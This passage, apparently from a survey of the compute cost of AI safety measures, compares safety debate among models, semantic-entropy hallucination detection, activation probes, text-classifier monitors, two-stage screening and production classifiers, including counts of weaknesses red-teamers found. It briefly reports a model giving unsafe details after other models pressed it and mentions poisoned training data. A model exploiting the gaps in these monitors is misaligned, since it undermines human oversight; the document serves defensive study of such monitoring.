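Discussion has a clearer purpose when agents hold different information. If every agent has read the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer, though they might still help a model make better use of what it has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different information on a puzzle in which five agents choose among four candidates. All of them saw the evidence for a wrong candidate, but the evidence for the right one was divided among them. Agents that discussed the puzzle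 chose the right candidate 18% of the time, compared with 1% for a vote among 30 answers based on the same partial views.

Discussion did much better than voting but still worse than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The agents shared all of their private evidence on only 6% of the puzzles. A single call that included all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Discussion would therefore make sense mainly when the evidence can't go in one prompt, for example because it is too long or because of rules about who may see it.

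Badly corrupted text may be another exception. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a chain of agents that each handled one step did better than a single agent. The single agent still did better when 30% were replaced.

### Discussion as a way to reduce unsafe answers

Many safety problems involve free-text answers, which rules out a simple vote. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), groups of three models responded to harmful requests over three rounds. Discussion was most effective when another model, GPT-4o-mini, questioned them about their responses. Some versions also stored lessons from earlier unsafe responses in a memory for use on later requests.

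The main alternative was self-critique, in which a model revises its own response using rules written by people. The table shows the percentage of responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that the safety classifier LlamaGuard marked as unsafe. When a discussion method has several rounds, its rate is the average over all of them.

| Method | First group of models | Second group of models |
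|---|---|---|
| One response | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision without rules | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Discussion | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Discussion with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Discussion with a questioner and text memory | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Discussion with a questioner and combined memory | 6.1% | 2.3% |

The combined memory stores lessons as text and also trains the models further on them. Models wrote about 35% fewer tokens per turn in self-critique than in discussion, so Asad and colleagues also tested self-critique with extra revisions, until both methods had produced similar amounts of text. Discussion still led to fewer unsafe responses. One model needed up to nine self-critiques to approach its results from three rounds of discussion, and another stopped improving after three self-critiques.

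Self-critique was a reasonable baseline, but self-critique with the same memory as the discussion would have been a stronger one, and the main comparison didn't include it. On HarmBench, self-critique without memory did better than discussion without memory, so discussion's advantage there seems to depend on the memory, which a single model could use too. The most effective memory, which left 3.6% and 0.2% of responses unsafe, turned past failures into filters that reject similar requests before any model responds. Such a filter could protect a single model without any discussion.

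Two results are more favourable to discussion itself. On CoSafe, a test in which the harmful request comes up during a conversation, discussion with a questioner and without memory left 4.5% and 5.8% of responses unsafe in the two groups, compared with 8.1% and 11.2% for self-critique. On HarmBench, discussion with a questioner left 28.9% of responses unsafe in the second group without using a picker. Best-of-5 used more tokens per model and would have left 29.7% unsafe even if a perfect picker had chosen a safe response whenever one of the five was safe.

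More samples are therefore unlikely to explain that result, but the questioner might explain it. Having a single model answer the same questions from GPT-4o-mini would show whether the other two models contributed anything. Asad and colleagues report that a weaker questioner also reduced unsafe responses, which makes it less likely that the benefit came only from GPT-4o-mini's safety training.

Discussion sometimes made responses worse. For example, one model began with a short, cautious reply but gave unsafe details after the others pressed it. Developers can limit this risk and reduce compute by stopping once every response in a round is safe. In one test, this would have removed 1,686 of 3,600 responses. But stopping early also gave the memory fewer mistakes to learn from, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

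## Monitors that sample many times and monitors that need one pass

Majority voting samples several independent answers and picks the most common one. A monitor can also use disagreement among these answers as a warning that the model may be making something up. This takes several times the compute of generating a single answer, so the method has to be compared with monitors that need only the answer the user receives.

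### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "1912" and "it was in 1912" do.
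3. Find the share p of the answers in each group and add up −p ln p over the groups.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. If six answers give one date, three give another and one gives a third, it is 0.90. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. But the entropy is also 0 when the model repeats the same mistake or the same deliberate lie every time.

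The model usually generates the ten samples in addition to the answer the user sees, which it writes with less randomness. Grouping the samples can take up to 90 one-way entailment checks, because ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions. The usual algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so it needs 18 checks if all ten answers agree and 90 only if all ten differ.

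*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for this method at five to ten times that of a plain answer, which roughly covers the samples alone. The checks can take more compute than the samples. In the earlier worked example, with a model of 8 billion parameters and 300-token answers, ten samples add 10 units of compute. We assume that the checker reads only the two answers, 600 tokens in all. If it has 0.4 billion parameters (an assumed size), 18 checks add about 1 unit and 90 add about 5. If it is as large as the main model, 18 checks add 22 units and 90 add 108.

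### What a single pass can reveal

The alternative that adds the least compute, almost none, uses the probability p that the model gave to each token it wrote. Perplexity, a common score of this kind, is e raised to the average of −ln p over those tokens. However, a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the same answer in many ways.

Stated confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes after its answer when asked how sure it is. This adds a few tokens and works even when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

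*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) measures how sensitive an answer is to the model's parameters. Its score is the squared length of the gradient of the answer's average token probability with respect to those parameters. A high score means that slightly different parameters, such as another training run might have produced, would have changed that average a lot. The paper combines this score with the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This second average is highest when every p is one half.

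On one GPU, a forward and a backward pass over the finished answer was 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods tested, not counting the time to generate the original answer. The difference in FLOPs is much smaller. The two passes take 3 units, while generating ten samples and checking them with a small model takes 11 to 15, about four to five times as much. The difference in time is larger because models process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

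The comparison also did not equalize samples or compute. Semantic entropy used ten samples, while P(True), in which the model receives several alternative answers and then judges whether its own is true, used five.

Grünefeld and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for P(True) and 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, P(True) did better than the combined score, with 0.69 compared with 0.61.

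Most of the combined score's success came from the token probabilities. The average of p(1 − p) reached 0.60 on both tests without any backward pass. Adding the gradient raised the score by about 0.03 on TruthfulQA and made no detectable difference on TriviaQA. A developer could therefore avoid nearly all the extra compute by leaving out the gradient, with little loss in performance.

### When a semantic entropy probe repays its training

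Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass. For each training question, they saved the activations from one ordinary answer, sampled ten more answers and calculated the semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The method needs no human labels because the labels are based on how much the model's sampled answers disagree.

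The probe takes almost no compute to run, but its training labels require the same sampling it is meant to replace. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training questions for short answers and 1,000 for longer ones. With eleven answers per question, the larger set takes 22,000 answers. Semantic entropy takes ten extra answers for every question a user asks, so the break-even volume is:

22,000 / 10 = 2,200 questions

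With 1,000 training questions, the break-even point is 1,100 questions. These figures assume that training questions and answers are the same length as those in use, and that fitting and running the probe take no compute. Including the entailment checks would hardly change the result, because both methods need them for each set of samples. A developer who would otherwise draw only two samples per question would break even after 11,000 questions, still far fewer than the 400,000 in the earlier example of RL fine-tuning.

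On tasks absent from its training, however, the probe did worse than the methods that drew ten samples. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's activations reflect its own uncertainty more directly than they reflect facts about the world.

A probe can also run on the question alone, before the model starts answering, and it predicted semantic entropy only slightly less well then. A developer could use the probe to decline a question or send it elsewhere, which would also save the compute for the answer.

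### More samples or a second signal

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three uncertainty measures on three open models and 17 tasks. The models write out long reasoning before answering, so each extra sample takes a lot of compute. The measures were stated confidence, agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer) and an equal mixture of the two. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the most common answer.

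The table shows average AUROC.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
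| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples scored on both stated confidence and agreement did better than eight samples scored on either signal alone, at about a quarter of the compute. In mathematics, a second sample improved stated confidence by only 0.02, while adding agreement between the same two samples improved the result by another 0.11. Six more samples added 0.04. Del and colleagues found that most ways of weighting the two signals worked about equally well, so the weights don't need careful tuning.

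The pattern held on 14 of the 17 tasks. On law questions and a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, agreement alone with eight samples did slightly better than both signals with two samples. Stated confidence with eight samples also did slightly better than both signals with two samples on graduate-level science questions.

With two samples, agreement can only separate questions whose answers match from questions whose answers differ. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group, which probably explains much of the early gain. As Del and colleagues drew more samples, the two signals ranked questions more similarly, so each added less to the other.

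In one comparison at equal token budgets, the same model ran with long and with short reasoning. Agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

### Getting more from each sample

Standard semantic entropy extracts little of the information in a small number of samples. With two answers, for example, it can only be 0 or ln 2. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) proposed a Bayesian estimator that starts with a prior distribution over how many meanings the answers to a question have and updates it with each sample.

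The estimator also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the model gave one wording a probability of 0.7, the group containing it has a probability of at least 0.7, however few samples there are, so the estimate is useful even with a single answer. The method can stop early on questions where the entropy is already clear and draw more samples on the others.

The Bayesian estimator needed, on average, 41% fewer samples than standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. At that rate, six answers would give about the same AUROC as ten, and the maximum number of entailment checks would fall from 90 to 30. The advantage is largest with few samples. Averaged over 12 pairings of model and test, the Bayesian estimator scored 0.749 with two samples, compared with 0.677 for the standard one. With five samples, the scores were 0.781 and 0.765.

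The 41% figure excludes the data used to form the starting belief, which came from 200 training prompts. Ciosek and colleagues generated 100 answers to each prompt. Assuming the method needs all 20,000 answers, saving 4.1 answers per question would offset them after about 4,900 questions. If ten answers per prompt were enough, it would take about 490 questions.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 hold equal

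Two broad benchmarks from June 2026 suggest that sampling often isn't worth its compute unless the monitor uses the samples well. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summarising, mathematics and code. All the sampling methods used the same five samples. Averaged over four models, semantic entropy, a sampling method, scored 0.60, while perplexity, which needs no extra samples, scored 0.68.

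Sampling was more useful for code. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity scored 0.54, close to guessing, while a simple measure of overlap in wording between samples scored 0.72. But asking the same model whether its own answer was true scored 0.77.

Semantic entropy probes also scored 0.68 on average, higher than the semantic entropy they are trained to predict. Li and colleagues trained and tested the probes on questions from the same datasets. This is easier than the task on which the probes fell behind in Kossen and colleagues' experiments.

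Li and colleagues' results for perplexity conflict with those of Ciosek and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy scored well above token probabilities. Both groups tested the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy with five samples scored 0.79 for Li and colleagues and 0.78 for Ciosek and colleagues, but token probabilities scored 0.83 and 0.61 respectively.

This may be because perplexity averages over tokens, whereas Ciosek and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer. Differences in prompts and marking may also matter. Either way, the ranking depended on how well the single-pass method worked, so a developer should try several versions of that method before drawing more samples.

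*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy with five samples scored 0.761 on average. A single pass scored 0.771 when the model listed several possible answers with probabilities that added up to 1, including one for "none of the above". Using five samples of these stated probabilities raised the score to 0.825, higher than any method that used only the differences between the five answers.

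Ordinary stated confidence scored 0.72 with one pass in Wang and Zhang's tests, compared with 0.61 in the tests by Li and colleagues. Wang and Zhang had the models reason before stating their confidence, and two of their four models were much stronger, so the two figures don't show how well stated confidence works in general.

More samples can also make a confidence score better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of one set of conversational questions correctly. When it reasoned and then stated its confidence once, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1 percentage point. With five samples, the gap grew to 11 points, although AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent samples lowered confidence in answers that were mostly right. A developer who sends every answer below 90% confidence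 to a person would then send too many.

The studies differ in how far they match compute:

| Study | What is equal | What it reports about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues | Number of samples, and tokens in one comparison | AUROC at each number of samples |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Number of samples, among versions of semantic entropy | Samples needed for the same AUROC |
| Kossen and colleagues | Number of training questions, among probes | Number of extra answers |
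| Grünefeld and colleagues | Neither samples nor compute | Passes and seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Five shared samples, among sampling methods | Running time, separately from accuracy |
| Wang and Zhang | Five samples, among methods that repeat a prompt | Labels of low, medium or high |

None of these comparisons uses the same total compute for sampling and single-pass methods. In the tests by Li and colleagues, perplexity outperformed semantic entropy despite using less compute, so extra compute can't explain its lead.

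### How many judges a panel is worth

A developer can also repeat the monitor instead of the answer, by asking several model judges to score the same transcript and averaging their scores. By the earlier formula for averaging noisy estimates, m judges whose errors have correlation r reduce noise as much as this many independent judges:

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 32 judges, the result depends almost entirely on r. The correlations in this table are assumed.

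| Correlation between errors | What 8 judges are worth | What 32 judges are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

In the worked example, each monitor adds 1.2 units of compute, so eight add about 10 and 32 add about 38. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from eight monitors to 32 uses 29 more units but adds only as much as half an independent monitor would. At a correlation of 0.5, two monitors with unrelated errors would be slightly better than all 32. In experiments by Del and colleagues, combining two kinds of evidence helped more than extra samples, probably because different kinds of evidence produce less correlated errors.

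To use the formula, a developer has to measure the correlation between the judges' errors on transcripts with known labels. Correlation between their scores isn't enough, because good judges agree whenever the evidence is clear. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges have on every transcript, such as a preference for long answers.

Letting the judges talk to each other may make their errors more alike, as discussion does with votes. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which five agents propose answers and five more discuss them before settling on a confidence score. It was among the weaker methods on open-ended questions, even though it used a lot of compute. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents in the minority gave way to the majority even when the majority was wrong.

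### Judging the reasoning step by step

There is only weak evidence that checking each step of a model's reasoning detects more errors than scoring its answer once. Del and colleagues compared two methods, one in which the model stated its confidence along with its answer, and one in which a judge read the whole reasoning in a second pass and gave its own confidence. One judge checked whether the steps were valid and consistent, and another looked for hedging words and other signs of doubt.

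| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Second pass checking the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second pass looking for signs of doubt | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

Checking the steps made little difference, and looking for signs of doubt did worse than the single pass in all three areas. Sampling a second answer would have been a better use of the extra pass. In mathematics, two samples with both signals scored 0.842, and this also took two passes of the reasoning model.

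Wang and Zhang found a similar weakness in a method that compares several chains of reasoning step by step. Two chains can reach the same right answer by different steps, and the method treats this harmless difference as a sign of error.

Splitting the reasoning between calls also gives the monitor less context in each call. Suppose a 200-token question is followed by ten steps of 100 tokens each. One call that reads everything takes 1,200 tokens. Ten calls that each read the question and a single step take 3,000, and none of them can detect that step nine contradicts step two. Splitting also increases false alarms. If each call wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, the monitor will flag about 18% of harmless ten-step transcripts.

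If such a monitor did worse than a single reading, the cause could be the missing context rather than the step-by-step method. Giving each call all the earlier steps would supply that context but raise the total to 7,500 tokens. With the same number of tokens, a developer could instead average six readings of the whole transcript.

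## Probes and separate monitor models

A separate monitor model has to process the whole transcript, which the model that wrote the answer has already processed. A probe reuses that model's activations, so it adds almost no compute. Probes can predict semantic entropy and detect harmful requests and answers.

### What a probe adds

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give formulas for both kinds of monitor. For a Llama model with N parameters, m layers and width d, a conversation of S tokens takes:

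S × (2N + 2 × m × d × S) FLOPs

This is the earlier estimate of 2N FLOPs per token plus a term for relating tokens to one another. McKenzie and colleagues leave that term out because their conversations have at most 4,000 tokens. Their main probe, an attention probe, learns which tokens should count most towards the score. They estimate its compute at 2 × d × S FLOPs, where d is the width of the model that wrote the answer.

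Suppose Llama 3.3 70B, which has a width of 8,192, handles a conversation of 500 tokens. Its own work takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

| Monitor | FLOPs added | Share of the main model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 8 × 10⁶ | 0.00001% |
| Separate model, 1 billion parameters | 1 × 10¹² | 1.4% |
| Separate model, 8 billion parameters | 8 × 10¹² | 11% |
| Separate model, 70 billion parameters | 7 × 10¹³ | 100% |

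The probe's true figure may be twice as high. An attention probe multiplies each token's activations by two sets of weights, which takes 4 × d × S FLOPs if each multiply-add counts as two. Even then, the 8-billion-parameter monitor would use about 500,000 times as much compute as the probe.

Such ratios exaggerate how much compute a developer saves. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter monitor with a probe lowers the whole system's compute from 1.11 units to 1.00, or about 10%.

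Some monitors reuse only part of the main model's computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier and shared all the earlier layers. They tested it at Anthropic on requests for help with biological weapons. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the main model's compute. A probe performed better than a separate classifier that adds 2% but worse than one that adds 9%. They estimated that the retrained layer adds 4.25% and the probe 0.1%, but both figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret.

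### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and about 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six sets of conversations that differed from the training data. GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones, which probably made the test easier than real use.

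The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. The strongest text monitor, Llama 3.3 70B prompted to classify the conversation, reached 0.929. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block conversations by itself. The probe caught far more at false alarm rates of 20–40%, which might be acceptable if each alarm only triggers another check.

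The averages hide large differences between tests. The attention probe did worse than every text monitor on posts about mental health. On a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, it did better than all of them except the 70-billion-parameter model.

Text monitors' results depend on their prompts. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts with each model and used separate labelled conversations to choose one. The choice made a large difference for some models, especially small ones. Asking the monitor to reason before answering raised the AUROC of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 0.05 but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.04. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave unusable answers 77% of the time when asked to reason. A study that tries only one prompt could therefore overstate how well a probe performs relative to a text monitor.

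McKenzie and colleagues found that tuning a probe on just 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would run made it noticeably more accurate. With more of these conversations, the probe overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But they didn't train the text monitors on the same conversations, so this doesn't show which kind of monitor benefits more from such data.

### Detection and false alarms

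In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (September 2026), Guan, Chen and Pan compared four probes with two text monitors on 918 answers that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to harmful requests. Of these answers, 384 were harmful and 534 were safe. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same 20,000 labelled answers as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

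The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and Qwen3Guard had 0.996. Given pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, the probe ranked the safe answer as riskier in 1.8% of them, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3Guard.

Guan and colleagues also used 89 of the answers to set thresholds, aiming for false alarms on 1% or 5% of safe answers. The table shows the results on the other 829. The mean probe averages activations over the whole text, and the rolling probe uses the highest average score over any 16 consecutive tokens.

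| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 1% target | False alarms at 1% target | Caught at 5% target | False alarms at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 96.2% | 12.2% |
| Trained 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% |

At the 5% target, the mean probe caught the most harmful answers of any monitor, 341, but raised 92 false alarms. The trained text monitor caught 340 and raised 30 false alarms. At the 1% target, the rolling probe and the trained text monitor each caught 321 harmful answers, but the probe raised 33 false alarms and the text monitor raised one.

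These false-alarm rates are rough because only 51 of the answers used to set the thresholds were safe. One false alarm in 51 is about 2%, so Guan and colleagues couldn't set a threshold at exactly 1%. A larger sample might have brought the probes closer to their targets, though they would then have caught fewer harmful answers. The text monitors also have higher AUROC scores, which don't depend on the thresholds.

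The ranking changed when the monitors scored each answer as it was being generated. The trained text monitor caught 57.5% of harmful answers, with false alarms on 16% of safe ones. The rolling probe caught 91% with 1.7% false alarms, and Qwen3Guard caught 95% with 5.8%. Qwen3Guard also raised its alarms earlier, typically after 3% of the answer, compared with 14% for the probe. The test had 172 safe answers, so the probe raised about three false alarms and Qwen3Guard about ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

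Per answer, the rolling probe added 4.5 million FLOPs and Qwen3Guard added 3.4 trillion, about 750,000 times as many. Matching their compute would be impossible in practice, because a language model that used as few FLOPs per answer as the probe could have only about 5,000 parameters. It is more useful to compare them with the main model, which used roughly 28 trillion FLOPs. Qwen3Guard added about 12% to that, so a developer has to decide whether fewer mistakes are worth the extra compute.

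### When a second model recomputes the activations

A probe needs activations, which normally exist only while the main model is running. A company that uses another company's model through an API usually receives only the text. Saving activations for later takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 16 kilobytes per token, or about 8 megabytes for a 500-token conversation, which is thousands of times as much as the text.

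Without saved activations, a developer has to run the text through a model again before applying the probe. Guan and colleagues did this when they ran answers from two smaller models through the 32-billion-parameter model. For answers of the same length as before, this takes about 28 trillion FLOPs, eight times as many as Qwen3Guard uses.

The extra compute didn't make the probes more accurate than the text monitors. On answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rolling probe had an AUROC of 0.962, and Qwen3Guard had 0.978. On answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rolling probe scored 0.887 and the trained text monitor scored 0.955, even though only the probe had access to the model's private reasoning. Probes trained on the smaller models' own activations might have done better and would have used almost no extra compute, but Guan and colleagues didn't test them.

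### Two-stage monitoring

A developer can combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cheap monitor screens every conversation and passes a fraction f to the expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the compute that the two monitors use per conversation, the expected total is:

c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure f on harmless conversations, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

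In the earlier worked example, a text monitor added 1.2 units of compute to each answer. Screening with a probe at f = 5% lowers the average to 0.06 units. Screening with a small text monitor that uses 0.4 units per answer, at f = 10%, lowers it to 0.52 units, most of which the screen uses. If the conversations that the screen passes on are longer than average, f should be their share of tokens. For example, if 5% of conversations are four times as long as the rest, they contain 17% of the tokens.

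Two stages use less compute than the second-stage monitor alone whenever f is below 1 − c₁/c₂. This limit is two thirds when the small text monitor is the screen and almost 1 when the probe is. Two stages always use more compute than the screen alone, so they are worthwhile only if the second-stage monitor improves decisions enough to justify the extra compute.

The disadvantage is that the more compute-intensive monitor never checks conversations the screen doesn't flag. Suppose the screen flags 95% of harmful conversations and the monitor catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 85.5%, whereas the monitor alone would catch 90% if it did equally well on all harmful conversations.

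In return, screening conversations before the more compute-intensive monitor checks them may reduce false alarms, because a harmless conversation has to trigger both monitors. If the second monitor alone would wrongly flag 1% of a million harmless conversations, it would raise 10,000 false alarms. This falls to 500 if the screen passes on only 50,000 of the million and the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. But if both monitors tend to wrongly flag the same conversations, nearly all 10,000 could remain.

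A two-stage system can outperform either of its monitors alone if the first stage misses very little and the two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some two-stage systems slightly outperformed their strongest classifier, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. Using a probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute to less than a tenth with little loss of performance.

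McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the text monitor only the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. Under this rule, an 8-billion-parameter monitor they had trained for the task did as well when it read 40% of the conversations as it did alone when it read all of them. For most of the stronger text monitors, adding a probe gave a higher AUROC at the same compute. However, half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic, the median conversation would almost certainly be harmless, and they advise against using this rule in a deployed system.

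*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which uses more compute only when its simpler part is uncertain. This was about as accurate as the full probe and used little more compute than a linear one. The saving hardly matters when the main model is large, because even the full probe adds so little compute.

### Monitors in use

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to compute. Anthropic estimated this overhead using the average number of tokens in 1,000 real exchanges (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

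Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four successive designs:

| Design | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that processes both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier whose score is combined with the probe's | 3.5 | 0.050% |

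Anthropic estimates the overhead of the last design at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The formula for two-stage monitoring explains the last step. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the small classifier uses 1 unit, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 × 3 ≈ 0.17 units. This is about an eighth of the total with the small classifier, the same reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

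Two-stage monitoring accounts for only part of the drop in compute in the previous step. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 when the small classifier was added, but the larger classifier was also replaced by a more efficient one, which by itself cut compute to a third. The other changes, including the move to two stages, account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Using less compute doesn't seem to have made the system easier to break. People paid to look for weaknesses found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier, five in 569,000 on the two-classifier system and one in 198,000 on the system with the probe. These counts of weaknesses are too small to rank the last three designs.

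Most of the drop in refusals of harmless queries came from changes other than the probe. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the probe, but the separate classifiers in the table, a later version of the original design, refused only 0.073%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The paper's error rate counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a prompted monitor and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

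Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error rate than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the compute. Passing 8% of requests to Flash also did better than either monitor alone. The error bars overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the combination is more accurate, but strong evidence that it uses much less compute.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, and that OpenAI describes the compute this takes as significant.

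### Costs that most tests leave out

McKenzie and colleagues count only the compute for running each monitor. The million-fold difference disappears in training. Training a probe took up to two hours on one GPU, after other GPUs had computed the activations, and training the 8-billion-parameter text monitor took about two hours on one faster GPU.

Preparing the training data can take more resources than training the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts written by a language model, and computer security specialists labelled some of the data that Kramár and colleagues used at Google. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this, but training then took 22 times the resources. Better probe designs trained only on short prompts did almost as well, but finding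 them took additional compute. One automated search tested about 2,500 designs, and the researchers trained each probe in their main comparison 100 times to select the best version.

Probes also need more upkeep than text monitors. A probe is trained on one model's activations, so developers generally have to retrain it when they update the model. A text monitor can keep working after the update, although it too may need retraining if the new model writes differently.

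Running 70,000 examples of 500 tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A probe uses 8 × 10¹² fewer FLOPs per conversation than an 8-billion-parameter text monitor, so it makes up for this compute after about 610,000 conversations. With 8,000 examples, as in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, it would do so after 70,000 conversations. A specialised service that often updates its model might not handle even 70,000 conversations between updates.

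When people review a monitor's alarms, their time may cost far more than the compute. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, and reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours. Running a 70-billion-parameter monitor on the same conversations, at 500 tokens each, takes 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 50 hours on a GPU that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. If this large monitor halved the false alarms without missing more harmful conversations, it would save reviewers over 400 hours, so it could cost less overall than a probe that uses a millionth of the compute.

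## Averaging data attributions over many trained models

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that led a model to give a harmful answer. A monitor can flag the answer but can't identify those examples. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that researchers have traced several kinds of bad behaviour to training data, including leaks of memorised private records and weaknesses planted by a few poisoned examples. A developer who finds the responsible examples can leave them out of the next model's training data.

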